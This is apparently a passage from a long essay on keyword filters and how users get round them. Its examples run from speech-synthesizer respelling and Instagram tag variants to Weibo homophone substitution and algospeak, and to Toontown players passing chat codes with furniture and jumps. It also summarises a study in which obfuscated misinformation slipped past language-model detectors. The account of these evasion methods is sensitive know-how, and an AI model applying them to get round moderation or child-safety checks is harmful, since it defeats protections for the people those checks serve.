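The respellings could have been put on the list of forbidden words as well. The 80 candidates for "cake" average about five letters, so 1,600 strings of that kind would take up roughly 9,500 bytes. This was a lot compared with the 11,000 bytes of rules in "speak", but a company the size of AT&T could have stored that much in 1982. McIlroy had the program and could have run every candidate through it, keeping only those that came out as a forbidden word. If other words behaved like "cake", about 760 entries would have been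 enough.

A longer list would also have partly worked. If the operator had blocked 30 of the 37 working respellings of "cake", a user trying the 79 candidates at random would have needed ten attempts on average instead of two. At a busy exhibit, many children would have given up before the tenth, or an adult would have led them away. Blocking only the few most popular respellings would probably have achieved most of this, since people tend to think of the same ones first. Nobody recorded what visitors typed, so the number of entries needed is unknown.

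A longer list cannot close the gap. The candidates came from a table of plausible spellings, and the silent H alone supplies an endless number of others that are not in the table. A different method of generating candidates would miss different spellings. The Stanford program, for example, spelled "playground" as the natural-looking "plaground", which would waste a place on the list because the Navy's rules give its first syllable the vowel of "fat". Conversely, a program that learned its spellings from English words would be unlikely to suggest "qaqe".

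Some respellings are also words that the operator has to allow. "Cake" has no common homophone, but if "bare" were on the list, blocking its sound would also block "bear". Hodges and Rudorf point out that sound alone cannot distinguish such pairs. The operator would have to either miss the forbidden word or block an innocent one, and this choice comes up far more often with near matches, such as "Kate" for "cake".

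The list would also go out of date whenever someone improved the synthesizer. When the Navy team added its rule for "ea", the synthesizer began pronouncing "meat" correctly, and so the same as "meet". Someone who had forbidden "meet" and checked every candidate against the old rules would have had no reason to list "meat", and would have had to check them all again after the change. They would also have to recheck the list when moving it to another machine, because a respelling that fails under the Navy's rules may work under McIlroy's, and vice versa.

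These difficulties all arise because the filter stores letters when the aim is to control sounds. A filter could instead compare sounds directly, by computing each message's pronunciation, P(s), and checking it against the pronunciations of the forbidden words. A single entry for "cake" would then catch "caikhh". This comparison has its own problems, beginning with the bears example.

### The KTVU broadcast of 2013

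People make the same mistake when they check a text by eye and then read it aloud. On July 6, 2013, an Asiana Airlines jet crashed at San Francisco International Airport. Six days later, the local television station KTVU broadcast what it believed were the names of four of the pilots. The names were racist inventions that sounded like English phrases when spoken. An anchor read them out while they appeared on the screen. The Los Angeles Times' *TV station, NTSB apologize in prank Asiana pilot names* (2013) reports that the station apologised on air that evening.

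Before using the names, the station telephoned the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, to check them. A summer intern there confirmed them without authority to do so. In a statement quoted in Next TV's *KTVU, NTSB Apologize For Pilot Names SNAFU*, the station said that the person on the telephone had confirmed the spellings, but admitted that "we never read the names out loud, phonetically sounding them out".

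The KTVU case only partly parallels the Phraser, because the station had no blocklist and its staff had several other chances to catch the hoax, such as asking what position the intern held. In both cases, somebody approved a string of letters and the audience heard sounds. The newsroom was much better placed than McIlroy's filter to notice the difference, since a filter that compares letters cannot check pronunciation, while everyone at the station could have said the names under their breath. Lloyd LaCuesta, a retired KTVU reporter, wrote to the station's general manager that simply sounding out the names "would have raised red flags".

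## Respelling in written chat and on social media

In written chat, readers have to decode a respelling without a synthesizer to sound it out. The table shows how the four common methods might change "cake".

| Method | Result | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | c4k3 | see the 4 as an A and the 3 as an E |
| Inserted spaces or symbols | c.a.k.e | ignore the extra characters |
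| Sound-alike spelling | kayk | say the word, at least silently, and recognise it |
| Agreed substitute word | hat | know or guess that "hat" means cake |

Anyone who can see the text and knows the alphabet can read words disguised with look-alike characters or inserted symbols with little effort. People who listen to their messages through a speech synthesizer may not understand these words, because a 4 looks like an A but does not sound like one. A sound-alike spelling still works when read aloud, but someone who learned English from books may know "cake" and not recognise "kayk".

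Agreed substitute words are the hardest for readers to understand. They are close to rephrasing, since they need not keep any of the original letters, and the reader must either know the code already or work it out from the sentence. A reader who doesn't know the code can easily guess what "hat" replaces in "Anna cut the hat and gave everyone a slice", but not in "I like hat".

Writers also combine methods. The linguistic anthropologist Kendra Calhoun gives an example in an interview by Yates (2024), *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. Some users replace "porn" with the rhyming word "corn" and then replace "corn" with a picture of a corn cob, so the reader has to undo both steps.

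### Whether leetspeak began as a way round filters

Leetspeak, named after "elite", is a style of writing that uses look-alike digits, symbols and deliberate misspellings. It dates from the bulletin boards of the 1980s, which were computers that people dialled into by telephone to exchange messages and files. Dictionary.com's entry *1337* gives the usual explanation that users changed their spelling to escape detection when operators cracked down on forbidden content. It adds that some did so "simply to be different".

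Aquarionics' blog post *Dark Light* (2003) describes how some bulletin board software let the operator scan all conversations for keywords, so people who traded pirated software avoided the words that a scan would look for. But the post lists "warez", the traders' own respelled word for pirated software, among those keywords, so using it would have drawn attention to them.

In *leetspeak has more than one purpose*, mellybeanTC, a former bulletin board user, also thinks that the style began as a way to get past security. This user remembers that certain files "could only be found when misspelled", and noticed the spellings in file searches long before seeing them in chat. This is first-hand evidence that people disguised file names, but it was recalled many years later and does not establish that the style started there.

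The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, treats the spellings as a matter of style. Its page *International Style* advises anyone who wants to write like a software pirate to change "s" to "z" and "o" to zero, put "k-" in front of words for emphasis, scatter exclamation marks and type in capitals. The changed letters could defeat a word filter, but the capitals and exclamation marks don't disguise a word. The page calls some of the substitutions obligatory, which makes the spellings predictable, and an operator could easily have added them to a filter's list. A later version, *Crackers, Phreaks, and Lamers*, attributes the pirates' jargon to skateboard and rock slang.

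*Hackers, Gamers and Lamers*, a 2003 linguistics thesis, offers another rival explanation, tracing the first noticeable development of leetspeak to people making their passwords more secure. Swapping letters for digits makes a password harder to guess, which is a reason to respell words even where there is no filter.

The evidence that leetspeak arose to defeat filters is thin. Some users very probably used it for that purpose, but they also had reasons to use it where nobody was filtering. Better evidence would be dated leetspeak messages from a board whose operator was blocking the ordinary spellings at the time.

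### The restricted tags on Instagram

Researchers have much better evidence from Instagram, which in about April 2012 restricted tags that promoted eating disorders. A tag is a keyword that users attach to a post so others can find it. People could still type the banned tags, but searches for them returned nothing. Instagram left other tags searchable behind a warning with links to help.

Stevie Chancellor, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, led a study of how users responded, presented in 2016. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017) describes the data and analyses them further. The researchers collected the posts in late 2014. Because they could not search for the banned tags, they started from nine related tags that still worked and used the tags that appeared alongside them to find more posts. They then identified 17 restricted tags, searched for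 similar strings and checked the results by hand. This gave them 672 variants, and 2,416,259 posts from January 2011 to November 2014 that contained a restricted tag or a variant. Just over half of these posts contained a variant but none of the original tags.

Georgia Tech's announcement, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), rounds the total to 2.5 million posts and gives an average of 40 variants per tag, with 107 for one tag. Ní Chéileachair's *Instagram and the Regulation of Eating Disorder Communities* gives the number of variants as "over 250", which is far too low for the whole set. That figure may count only the simplest variants, of which there were 253.

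Stewart and colleagues measured complexity by edit distance, the fewest letters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. "Kake" is one edit from "cake", and "kayk" is three.

| Edits from the restricted tag | Distinct variants | Share of posts with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

The variants moved further from the original spellings over time. The coefficients in Stewart and colleagues' two statistical models imply that the odds of a post containing a variant four edits from the original rose six- to eightfold per year, while the odds for one-edit variants fell slightly.

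However, a larger edit distance does not always make a tag harder to read. The most common variant at three edits was a restricted tag with "123" on the end, and the most common at four had the same digits and one more character. Readers can easily recognize the original tag in both. Substring matching would have caught the first variant, so part of the growth in complexity was possible only because Instagram restricted only exact tags.

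### What the Instagram study cannot show about cause

The evidence that the restrictions caused the respelling is fairly good. Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which did not restrict these tags. Of 4,043 sampled tweets with the same tags or their variants, 15% contained a variant, compared with 52% of the Instagram posts. After the restrictions, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13 percentage points on Instagram, while the change on Twitter was small enough to be due to chance. Only 23 of the tweets contained a variant more than one edit away from the original tag.

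The comparison is observational, since users chose their own site, and the Twitter sample covers only about three months before the restrictions. Ní Chéileachair also mentions that many users had moved to Instagram after Tumblr and Pinterest banned similar material. These users may have brought respellings with them, and they would have increased activity on Instagram regardless of how it handled its own tags.

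In its announcement, Georgia Tech made the stronger claim that the ban made matters worse by "driving up participation and support" by as much as 30%. The figure comes from the finding that posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. But variants were more common in later posts, which had a larger potential audience because Instagram was growing quickly. People who stayed in the community longer were also more likely to use variants, and posts with more tags attracted more likes whatever the spelling.

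Stewart and colleagues' own analysis weakens the claim. When they compared posts by the same person and allowed for the number of tags, using a variant made no significant difference to likes or comments. Variants further from the original got slightly more likes, but no more comments. The model explained only about 9% of the variation in likes and less than 1% of that in comments.

The Georgia Tech team also found that posts with the new tags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often. This is worrying, but the people in most distress may have been the most determined to keep posting. The study cannot show how many people would have posted or read this material if Instagram had done nothing. It has no record of people who searched for a banned tag, found nothing and gave up.

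Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and showing links to support organisations to anyone who selected a tag. Ní Chéileachair doubts that a standard warning would discourage people who are already looking for such posts, and prefers the team's other idea of adding recovery material to their search results.

### Sound-alike words on Weibo

Chinese is especially suited to sound-alike respelling because many of its characters sound alike. Users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, wrote "river crab" when they meant censorship. In Chinese, the phrase sounds almost the same as the word for "harmonise", which was slang for censoring. Censors soon learn a popular substitute like this and can add it to their list.

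Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, tried to avoid this problem by having a program choose a different substitute each time. It worked as follows:

1. The program took each character of a censored word and found its sound, ignoring tone.
2. It listed all the characters with that sound and combined them into candidate words.
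3. It ranked the candidates by how common their characters were, so that readers would not meet obscure ones.
4. It picked one of the top 20 at random. If the censored word had four or more characters, it used only part of the substitute.

The researchers' collection of posts contained 12,166 different characters but only 419 sounds, or about 29 characters per sound. A typical two-character word therefore has about 800 possible substitutes, ten times as many as the cautious estimate for "cake" in English. Most of these substitutes are meaningless, but they consist of ordinary characters.

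To test the program, the researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had censored. They posted each one twice from new accounts, once in its original form and once with substitutes, and watched both versions for 48 hours.

| | Original | With substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 608 | 608 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Average time before individual removal | 1.3 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 (54%) | 337 (55%) |

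Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues' main finding is that posts with substitutes lasted three times as long as the originals. This comparison covers only posts that Weibo removed individually, including just 31 originals. Another 195 originals disappeared when Weibo shut down the accounts that had posted them. After two days, substitution had made no significant difference to whether a post survived. The extra hours could still matter, since more people might read and forward a post before it was removed.

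The experiment was a weak test of the word filter itself, because Weibo refused only 17 of the 1,216 posts outright, and ten of those contained substitutes. More than half of the originals also survived, though Weibo had censored them before. The researchers suggest that the censors took less interest in old topics and in accounts with no followers. A writer with thousands of followers might have had a very different result.

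In a second experiment, Chinese speakers read the posts with substitutes. Three people read each post, and they reported difficulty understanding it in only 52 of 1,824 readings. But they identified every original word in only 30% of the readings, and at least half of the words in 60%. They could apparently follow the general meaning without recovering the exact words. The instructions also told them that some words had been replaced by similar-sounding ones. Weibo users get no such warning, though a writer's followers would know more about the subject than these readers did.

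Weibo could not have blocked all the substitutes without also blocking many innocent posts. The researchers estimated that substitutes for one censored word would match about 47,000 innocent posts a day. For the 422 censored words in the study, that comes to nearly 20 million a day, or a fifth of all Weibo posts. The total is rough because it counts a post twice if it matches two words. Human censors could check the matches instead, but at 50 posts a minute they would need more than 15 hours a day for each censored word.

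### Algospeak and "le dollar bean"

On TikTok and other video apps, people call such substitutions algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) note in *Among the New Words* that TikTok publishes no list of forbidden words, so its users have to guess, unlike players of a game with a visible filter. When a video reaches fewer people than usual, the person who made it cannot easily tell whether the app suppressed it or it was dull.

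Users therefore may avoid far more words than they need to. People who earn a living from their videos have the most to lose from a wrong guess. Some users disguise words even on Tumblr, which does not monitor text, according to Hughes and colleagues. Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, also found that TikTok users disguised words in videos at little risk of suppression, to be funny or to signal their politics. As with leetspeak, a disguised word does not prove that anyone was filtering the plain one.

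Some TikTok users wrote "lesbian" as "le$bean", with a dollar sign as a look-alike for the "s", because they feared that TikTok would suppress the ordinary spelling. TikTok's text-to-speech feature, which reads captions aloud, pronounced the dollar sign as "dollar". According to Calhoun's account, reported by Yates, a lesbian couple then posted a video with the mispronunciation, and "le dollar bean" became a popular way for lesbian users to describe themselves.

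At Epcot, visitors misspelled words so that the machine would pronounce them correctly. On social media, users respelled "lesbian" as "le$bean", which is fairly easy to decode on sight because "$" looks like S. The synthesizer had no reason to treat a dollar sign as a letter, so it said "le dollar bean". Users preferred this mistake and adopted it as a substitute word, though it makes little sense to someone who doesn't know where it came from.

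Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, describe the writer's problem mathematically. Let d be the amount of alteration, U(d) the share of readers who still understand the message, and D(d) the probability that a detector flags it. The writer wants to maximise

U(d) × (1 − D(d)).

Suppose that 90% of readers understand a lightly altered message, but the detector catches it 80% of the time. Multiplying the share of readers who understand by the detector's miss rate gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If heavier alteration lowers comprehension to 60% and detection to 30%, the product rises to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If even heavier alteration leaves only 10% of readers able to understand the message, the product cannot exceed 0.10, even if the detector never catches it.

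The researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered each by seven methods at five levels, which gave 700 messages. They asked seven language models to detect the misinformation and, separately, to reconstruct the altered words. Changed spellings were easy to reconstruct but hid little. GPT-4o-mini, for example, still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level of character substitution. Code words hid much more, but replacing about one word was enough to make most reconstructions fail, while getting half of the statements past a model took roughly two to four.

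The test used language models in place of human readers, so its thresholds may not apply to people. A researcher invented the code words for the test, and no community had had time to learn them. Fillies and colleagues expect a group with a shared background to understand much more heavily altered words, as the users who say "le dollar bean" do. Unlike a word filter, the detectors judged whether a statement was false.

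### Whether respelling keeps newcomers out

An operator might accept all this and still defend the list on the grounds that it reduces exposure. Even when the filter fails to stop regular users from disguising a word, people who do not know the disguise cannot read the word or search for it.

The results for code words suggest that the objection is strongest for agreed substitute words. It is weak for a spelling like "c4k3", which anyone can read. A newcomer may not think to search for it, but Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers on the Instagram study, said that a search after the ban brought up dozens of similar tags that were still permitted, so people could find the variants without knowing them in advance.

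Newcomers on Instagram also seem to have had little trouble learning the respellings. Stewart and colleagues defined newcomers as people who had first used one of the tags less than ten weeks earlier. These newcomers used variants more often than longer-standing members did, including the variants furthest from the original spelling, and tended to return to standard spellings over time. The researchers suggest that newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged or to claim a tag as their own.

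They also note that some of the apparent newcomers may have been old members who had returned under new names after Instagram banned their accounts. These members would already have known the code and had good reason to disguise their tags more heavily. The data also include only those real newcomers who found the community and posted in it. The restrictions may have protected others by keeping them from finding it, but those people left no posts to count.

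On apps that choose videos for the viewer, newcomers do not have to search for them. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from the recommendation feeds of teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video apps. At least 11% of them, or about 190, had coded substitute words in their titles, captions, on-screen text or speech. The teenagers did not need to know the codes to receive these videos, and they could still watch them even if they did not understand every word.

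Pictures and sound can also carry the message without words. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes users who signal to one another with images that only insiders understand. These signals change quickly. They may keep some newcomers from understanding a video, as the objection supposes, but they also give a word filter nothing to match.

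A substitute word excludes fewer people as it spreads. "Unalive", which TikTok users adopted in place of "kill", is now common on other sites and in some offline conversation. Newcomers can learn it from friends who have never tried to get past a filter, and operators who want to block it already know the spelling.

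## Rephrasing: offensive sentences built from harmless words

An allowlist stops "kake", "c4k3" and nearly every other respelling, but users can still combine harmless words into offensive sentences. When a children's software company tried an allowlist of harmless words in the 1990s, a 14-year-old boy got round it within minutes by rephrasing.

### The giraffe and the bunny

KA-Worlds, an online project from the company Knowledge Adventure, aimed to link sick children in different hospitals through avatars, on-screen figures that represent them. Randy Farmer, a designer of early online worlds, tells the story in Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007).

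The developers spent several weeks building a system in which children made sentences by choosing words from drop-down menus. The menus held the ordinary parts of grammar and safe nouns such as cars, animals and household objects. The first 14-year-old boy to try it soon produced "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny," and KA-Worlds gave up the menus.

Farmer heard about this test secondhand, in about 1996, from a former Knowledge Adventure product manager, and published the story eleven years later. Techdirt's *Creating Family Friendly Chat More Difficult Than Imagined (1996)* (2020) repeats his account without adding a second witness. The wording may have improved in the retelling, but that matters little here. The argument is only that such a sentence is possible, which anyone can confirm by reading it.

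### Disney's standard for HercWorld

The product manager had by then moved to Disney to lead HercWorld, a planned multiplayer world based on the upcoming film *Hercules*. Disney brought in Farmer's company, Electric Communities, for advice. Farmer asked how to decide whether a message would be a problem, and remembers the answer as "No kid will be harassed, even if they don't know they are being harassed."

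Disney's standard is far stricter than anything AT&T seems to have wanted at Epcot, where McIlroy could take some comfort from the lack of complaints. Disney could not rely on complaints, because a six-year-old who reads the giraffe sentence and imagines two soft toys has still been harassed under that standard, and will not report it. Disney would have needed an adult who understood the joke to read every message before a child did.

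Electric Communities replied that moderation would be far too expensive and that HercWorld could not have chat. Someone from Disney then suggested a sentence builder with a limited vocabulary of safe words. The product manager answered with the story of the giraffe, which settled the matter. Farmer felt they had gutted the project, though, since children who could not talk would find it hard to play together. HercWorld never opened. Techdirt attributes this to the problems with chat, but Farmer gives no reason.

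### Why safe words do not make safe sentences

The argument against the sentence builder has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The filter checks each word separately.
2. Whether a sentence is offensive depends on how its words combine and on the situation in which somebody uses it.
3. Therefore, a filter can approve every word of an offensive sentence.

The first premise describes how the filter works, so a defender of the list could only dispute the second, by saying that one of the boy's words should never have been on it. Removing "stick", the most obvious candidate, would have helped little, because "put" or "push" would have worked almost as well. Without all three, children could hardly talk about moving an object, which is much of what they do in a game. *Comprehensive safety schema for ensuring appropriateness of language in online chat* (Markman, O'Dell and colleagues, 2019), a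 later Disney patent, gives the example "swallow banana". A list without foods or verbs for eating would block that phrase, but it would also make it hard for children to talk about meals.

Bullying is even harder to prevent with a word list, because it doesn't depend on double meanings. A list that allows the words in "Nobody likes cake" and "I like you" also allows "Nobody likes you".

Users can also combine listed words to convey one that is missing from the list. The researcher Lana Yarosh collected examples in 2014 from children's games with allowlists, particularly Petpet Park:

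| What the child typed | What it conveyed | How |
|---|---|---|
| train i dad | Trinidad | the sound of the words |
| Like Amazing Nutty Almonds | Lana | first letters, as the child had told readers to expect |
| I am i i i i i i i years old | seven | counting |
| the school named after the guy that flew the kite | a school named after Benjamin Franklin | description |

The first three methods are close to respelling, because the reader recovers particular letters, sounds or numbers. An operator could make them harder to use, for instance by blocking runs of single letters. The description of the school is pure rephrasing, because it contains no disguised word. If the operator blocked "kite", the child would just use another fact about Franklin.

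A live monitor in Petpet Park ended the conversation about Trinidad almost immediately and removed the child from the server. Yarosh was impressed but warned that a child might give away an address before anyone stepped in.

### Reading every sentence in advance

If the words are the wrong thing to approve, the operator could approve sentences instead. Suppose that the menus offer 10 subjects, 20 verbs, 30 adjectives and 30 nouns, and that each sentence takes one of each. Someone can check the 90 words in a few minutes. They produce

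10 × 20 × 30 × 30 = 180,000 sentences.

Reading them all at five seconds each takes 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Every noun added later adds 6,000 new sentences and more than eight hours of reading.

Disney could have paid someone to read for 250 hours. But the boy's sentence has two nouns, each with an adjective. Adding a second adjective and noun to the pattern multiplies the total by 900, to 162 million sentences. One person reading for 2,000 hours a year would need 112 years to read them all, and would have to keep noticing the double meanings throughout.

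The operator only needs to review sentences that people actually use. A moderator could hold each new sentence for approval and store the decision for next time. Children probably repeat themselves enough for the work to become manageable. But a child who said anything new would have to wait for a reply, which would ruin a conversation.

Human review works better for text that can wait. Disney later used it for character names in its online game Toontown. In *Postmortem* (Goslin, 2004), the head of the development team recalls that players kept defeating the automatic name filter, however many bad words and euphemisms the team added. Eventually, a person had to approve every name that a player made up.

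Players who did not want to wait could use a name generator. *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million*, an account by Disney staff (Mine, Shochet and Hughston, 2003), puts the number of possible combinations at several million and gives "Good ol' Barney Fizzlehoffer" as an example. Reading three million names at five seconds each would take more than 4,000 hours, so the staff presumably checked the parts instead. Checking the parts failed at KA-Worlds, but it is much safer for names, because "Fizzlehoffer" has no second meaning and a name without a verb cannot propose an act.

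### Complete sentences only

Disney's simpler solution for conversation was to let players choose complete sentences written in advance. The operator then approves exactly what the other player will read. Checking a menu of 500 sentences takes about 42 minutes.

According to Farmer, the first attempt was for Zoog Disney, a block of television programmes for pre-teens. Brian Bowman, who ran its online side, proposed offering dozens of ready-made sentences suited to the activities in a small online world. The project manager called it "Chatless Chat". Disney ran it for about six months, and Farmer doubts it was ever very popular.

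The idea returned as SpeedChat in Toontown. Disney first applied for a patent on it in October 2002 and launched the game in June 2003. Shochet, Ranalli and Schell (2017), in *A Multi-User Interactive Communication Network Environment*, the European version of the patent, describe how a message travels:

1. The player opens a menu, chooses a category such as "Battle" and then a phrase such as "Hurry up".
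2. The player's computer sends the game server a code that identifies the phrase. It does not send the text.
3. The server forwards the code to the players who should receive the message.
4. Each recipient's computer looks up the code in its own stored list and displays the phrase it finds there.

A player who tampers with the game cannot make new text appear on another child's screen, because the recipient's computer has only the approved phrases to display. This setup also lets a German child choose a phrase in German and a Japanese child read it in Japanese. Some phrases change with the game, so a player looking for a particular object finds its name already in the menu.

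The inventors thought this "essentially eliminates" inappropriate messages. Goslin says the worst thing one player could say to another was "You stink!" That is much milder than the giraffe sentence, but the second premise also includes the situation, which the writer of a menu cannot approve in advance. "Nice shot", one of the patent's examples, is friendly after a hit and an insult after a miss. A reader commenting on Techdirt's article says players of the card game Hearthstone taunt each other by repeating its ready-made "Well Played!"

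Disney's own staff confirm how SpeedChat worked and why they wanted it, but not what it developed from. The history by Mine and colleagues starts in 1998, when their studio began work on a multiplayer game, and mentions neither HercWorld nor Chatless Chat. Farmer is the only first-hand source for those two, and no Disney account shows that the Toontown team knew about the giraffe sentence.

### What players could no longer say

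A player with a fixed menu can say only the phrases the menu's writers thought to include. Markman and colleagues point out that if the menu has "I want to play chess" but not "I want to play checkers", nobody can propose checkers. Entering every phrase players might want would be unrealistic.

Mine and colleagues, who developed Toontown, feared that a menu would be too restrictive, but they report that most users liked it. New players didn't have to understand jargon or worry about their spelling, and in test sessions the friendly phrases helped shy players join in. The developers were assessing their own game, but these reasons are plausible, especially for a seven-year-old who types slowly.

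Adults and experienced players seem to have minded more. In an early forum post, *Toontown players, have I got a secret for you!*, an adult fan offered strangers a way to unlock typed conversation so they could "chat like normal people".

The clearest evidence of what players had been missing comes from when Disney relaxed the rule. Tooniversity's *Free Speech comes to Toontown*, a player's blog post from January 2009, describes SpeedChat Plus, which let players type to people they did not know and replaced unacceptable words with animal noises. Players had often misunderstood one another in battles, but now they could warn each other what they were about to do. They told jokes and talked about things that had happened to them, and their friends suddenly seemed to have personalities.

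Offensive messages built from harmless words also got through again, including "I want to watch you die". The blogger thought such incidents were infrequent and already declining, but this is one player's impression from the first weeks.

### Secret codes and furniture

Even before 2009, Toontown also let children who already knew each other become "Secret Friends" and type freely, subject to a profanity filter. One child got a random code from the game and gave it to the other outside the game, on the playground or by telephone. Once the second child entered the code, the two could talk, while other players saw only "meow" or "woof".

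Mine and colleagues also write that each code worked once and expired after 48 hours, and that the game limited the number of secret friends a player could have. The main safeguard was that, according to them, players had no way to pass codes inside the game, where they might be talking to a stranger. Goslin explains that SpeedChat's finite set of sentences made it impossible to communicate personal information.

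Goslin's conclusion does not follow. The alphabet is also finite, but people can write anything with it by combining letters.

Players soon did much the same with furniture. Disney had given each character a house to decorate and let players invite visitors. Farmer describes the method:

1. The host uses SpeedChat to propose friendship and invite the other player home.
2. The host moves picture frames or furniture into the shape of the first character of the code and says "Okay".
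3. The visitor writes the character down on paper and replies "Okay".
4. They repeat this for the rest of the code, with a bare wall or floor for the space in the middle.
5. The visitor enters the code, and the two can type freely.

In Farmer's example, the visitor's first typed message is a request for the host's age, sex and location, which is the conversation SpeedChat was meant to prevent.

There is better evidence for this trick than for the giraffe, although Farmer learned of it from someone else. *Ubiquity of Communication* (Schneier, 2007) quotes instructions that players wrote for one another, with "4yt 56s" as a practice code. The instructions advise looking for characters who own a lot of picture frames, because those players are usually looking for secret friends. The method was evidently common enough for players to recognise the signs, though nobody knows how many used it.

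Removing the furniture would not have helped. Techdirt reproduces instructions from a player wiki for sending "1hh 5rj" without any. The sender jumps once for the 1 and five times for the 5, and gives each letter by choosing a SpeedChat phrase that starts with it: "Hello!" for h, "Run!" for r, "Jump!" for j. Disney had approved all of these phrases, but not every order in which players might use them. KA-Worlds had found the same problem with individual words, since users could combine harmless ones into offensive sentences.

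### How little a code needs

The codes were also very short. Each of the six characters could be one of 26 letters or ten digits, so it carried log₂ 36, or about 5.2, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A whole code carried about 31 bits, which is very little to transmit but allows 2.2 billion possibilities, enough to give ample protection against guessing.

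If two players can tell n different signals apart, then k signals in a row can convey nᵏ different messages. To send any code, they need

nᵏ ≥ 36⁶.

| Signals the players can tell apart | Signals needed to send one code |
|---|---|
| 2, such as jumping or standing still | 32 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 36, such as the shapes of letters and digits | 6 |

Removing signals makes the code slower to send, but the players can still send messages as long as two signals remain. At one jump or pause every three seconds, even the slowest method in the table takes less than two minutes.

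If arranging the furniture takes 20 seconds per character, a six-character password takes two minutes to spell out, but a 60-character sentence takes 20 minutes. Few children would chat that way for long. SpeedChat was a fairly good barrier to talking with strangers, but Disney weakened it by letting a six-character password open unrestricted typing.

A shorter time limit could not fix this. Disney gave the limit as 24 hours, half what it had been, in an e-mail that Maleficent2 reposted on a Disney fan forum in 2005 or later (*Have a look at this*). Any limit that lets a child take a code to school the next day leaves plenty of time to spell it out with picture frames.

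The same e-mail describes a more promising safeguard, which is to require a parent's password for each new secret friend. This works however the child got the code, provided that the parent asks who the friend is. A reader of Schneier's blog describes another solution, used in an online world for owners of Barbie music players. To chat freely with a friend, a girl had to plug the friend's doll-shaped player into her own computer. She could not meet this requirement by reading a code from a stranger's furniture.

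### Anything that one user can change and another can see

Farmer says he predicted the furniture problem in the HercWorld meeting. After the group had ruled out chat, a designer suggested letting children push Roman columns and blocks around to solve puzzles and make buildings. Farmer objected that they would arrange the stones into greetings, swear words and telephone numbers, and joked that the designer had just invented "Block-Chat". He wrote this after hearing about the furniture, which may have sharpened his memory of the joke, but his reasoning is sound, because users can send messages through anything that one of them can change and another can see.

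Two players can pass a code by jumping only if both know the system and want it to work. Insulting someone with blocks takes no such cooperation, because the player only has to spell a word that the victim can read. An operator could prevent both by hiding each player's changes from everyone else, but then there would be little point in playing together.

Some designers still separate strangers from friends, as Toontown did. Spry Fox's *The challenge of open communication in online games* (2025) explains that new players of its game Spirit Crossing have only gestures and expressions, and can opt in to chat with another player after slowly building up trust. Strangers therefore can't get around the restriction by secretly sharing a password, although a patient stranger can still build up trust.

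## Harm done by the filter itself: leaked word lists and blocked innocent speech

When a child at Epcot got around the list of forbidden words, the Phraser said only what it would have said without a filter. Other filters have left people worse off than they would have been without one. A filter's list is a collection of offensive words, and it can leak. Filters also block some people who have said nothing wrong, and those people may lose far more than a listener does by hearing a swear word.

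### A writing program that swore at children

Secret Writer's Society, which Panasonic Interactive Media released in February 1998, taught writing to children aged seven to nine and read their compositions back to them in a synthetic voice. Panasonic spokeswoman Elizabeth Olson said the company knew children could make the voice use bad language (McKay, 1998, *Rigging Software to Swear*). So the program's producer, Makoto Morise, wrote code to stop it from saying about 40 swear words.

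A test version dated November 3, 1997 had no such filter. Phil Salvador, who runs The Obscuritory, a website about forgotten games, tried it at a museum in Rochester, New York. His article *Secret Writer's Society and the worst bug ever* concludes that Panasonic added the filter very late. In the test version, the voice could swear only if the child typed a swear word. The filter put swear words into the program itself, much as McIlroy's filter had made them some of the few words the Phraser knew.

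Parents discovered the result when they tried the finished program for SuperKids, a website that reviewed educational software. A child was supposed to click the "read" button once. According to SuperKids' *Secret Writer's Society*, if the child double-clicked and the passage was fairly long, the voice recited a string of obscenities before reading the passage correctly. One parent compared the experience to a slasher film.

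According to Panasonic, a bug in the filter made the program read aloud from the filter's archive of forbidden expressions (Cwiklik, *'Honest, Mom, I Don't Even Know What Those (@)#$%& Words Mean'*, Wall Street Journal, 1998).

### How the list reached the voice

Salvador obtained a copy of the program in 2018, and one of his readers recovered part of the filter's code. Some lines were unclear, but the main steps were these:

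1. The filter takes each word the child has typed and strips punctuation from both ends.
2. It looks for the word in a list, which the program stores as ordinary text with one word per line.
3. If the word is on the list, the filter leaves it out. Otherwise, it adds the word to the output.
4. It sends the output straight to the voice.

This is a whole-word blocklist that deletes what it matches, so it would stop "cake!" and miss "kake". The reader found no error in it. The trouble seems to have come from how the Macintosh version loaded text. When the user clicked the button, the program paused for a few seconds to load the composition. A second click made it load the text again, but the voice kept reading. At the next punctuation mark, the voice jumped to a random place in the list of swear words and read from there until the loading finished.

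A program finds text by its position in memory, and Secret Writer's Society kept the composition and the word list close together. The second click probably made the voice read from the wrong position, where the list was stored. The filter could not stop the words because it checked only the child's text, before the voice received it.

This explanation also accounts for a disagreement in 1998. Panasonic said the bug appeared only when a Macintosh had little memory to spare, but SuperKids produced it on machines with 16 and 32 megabytes, two and four times what the program required. If the swearing lasts as long as the loading, a slow computer and a long composition would both make it worse. The Obscuritory says a very short composition might produce only a single letter. Salvador heard a few snippets from the list, much less than press reports had led him to expect.

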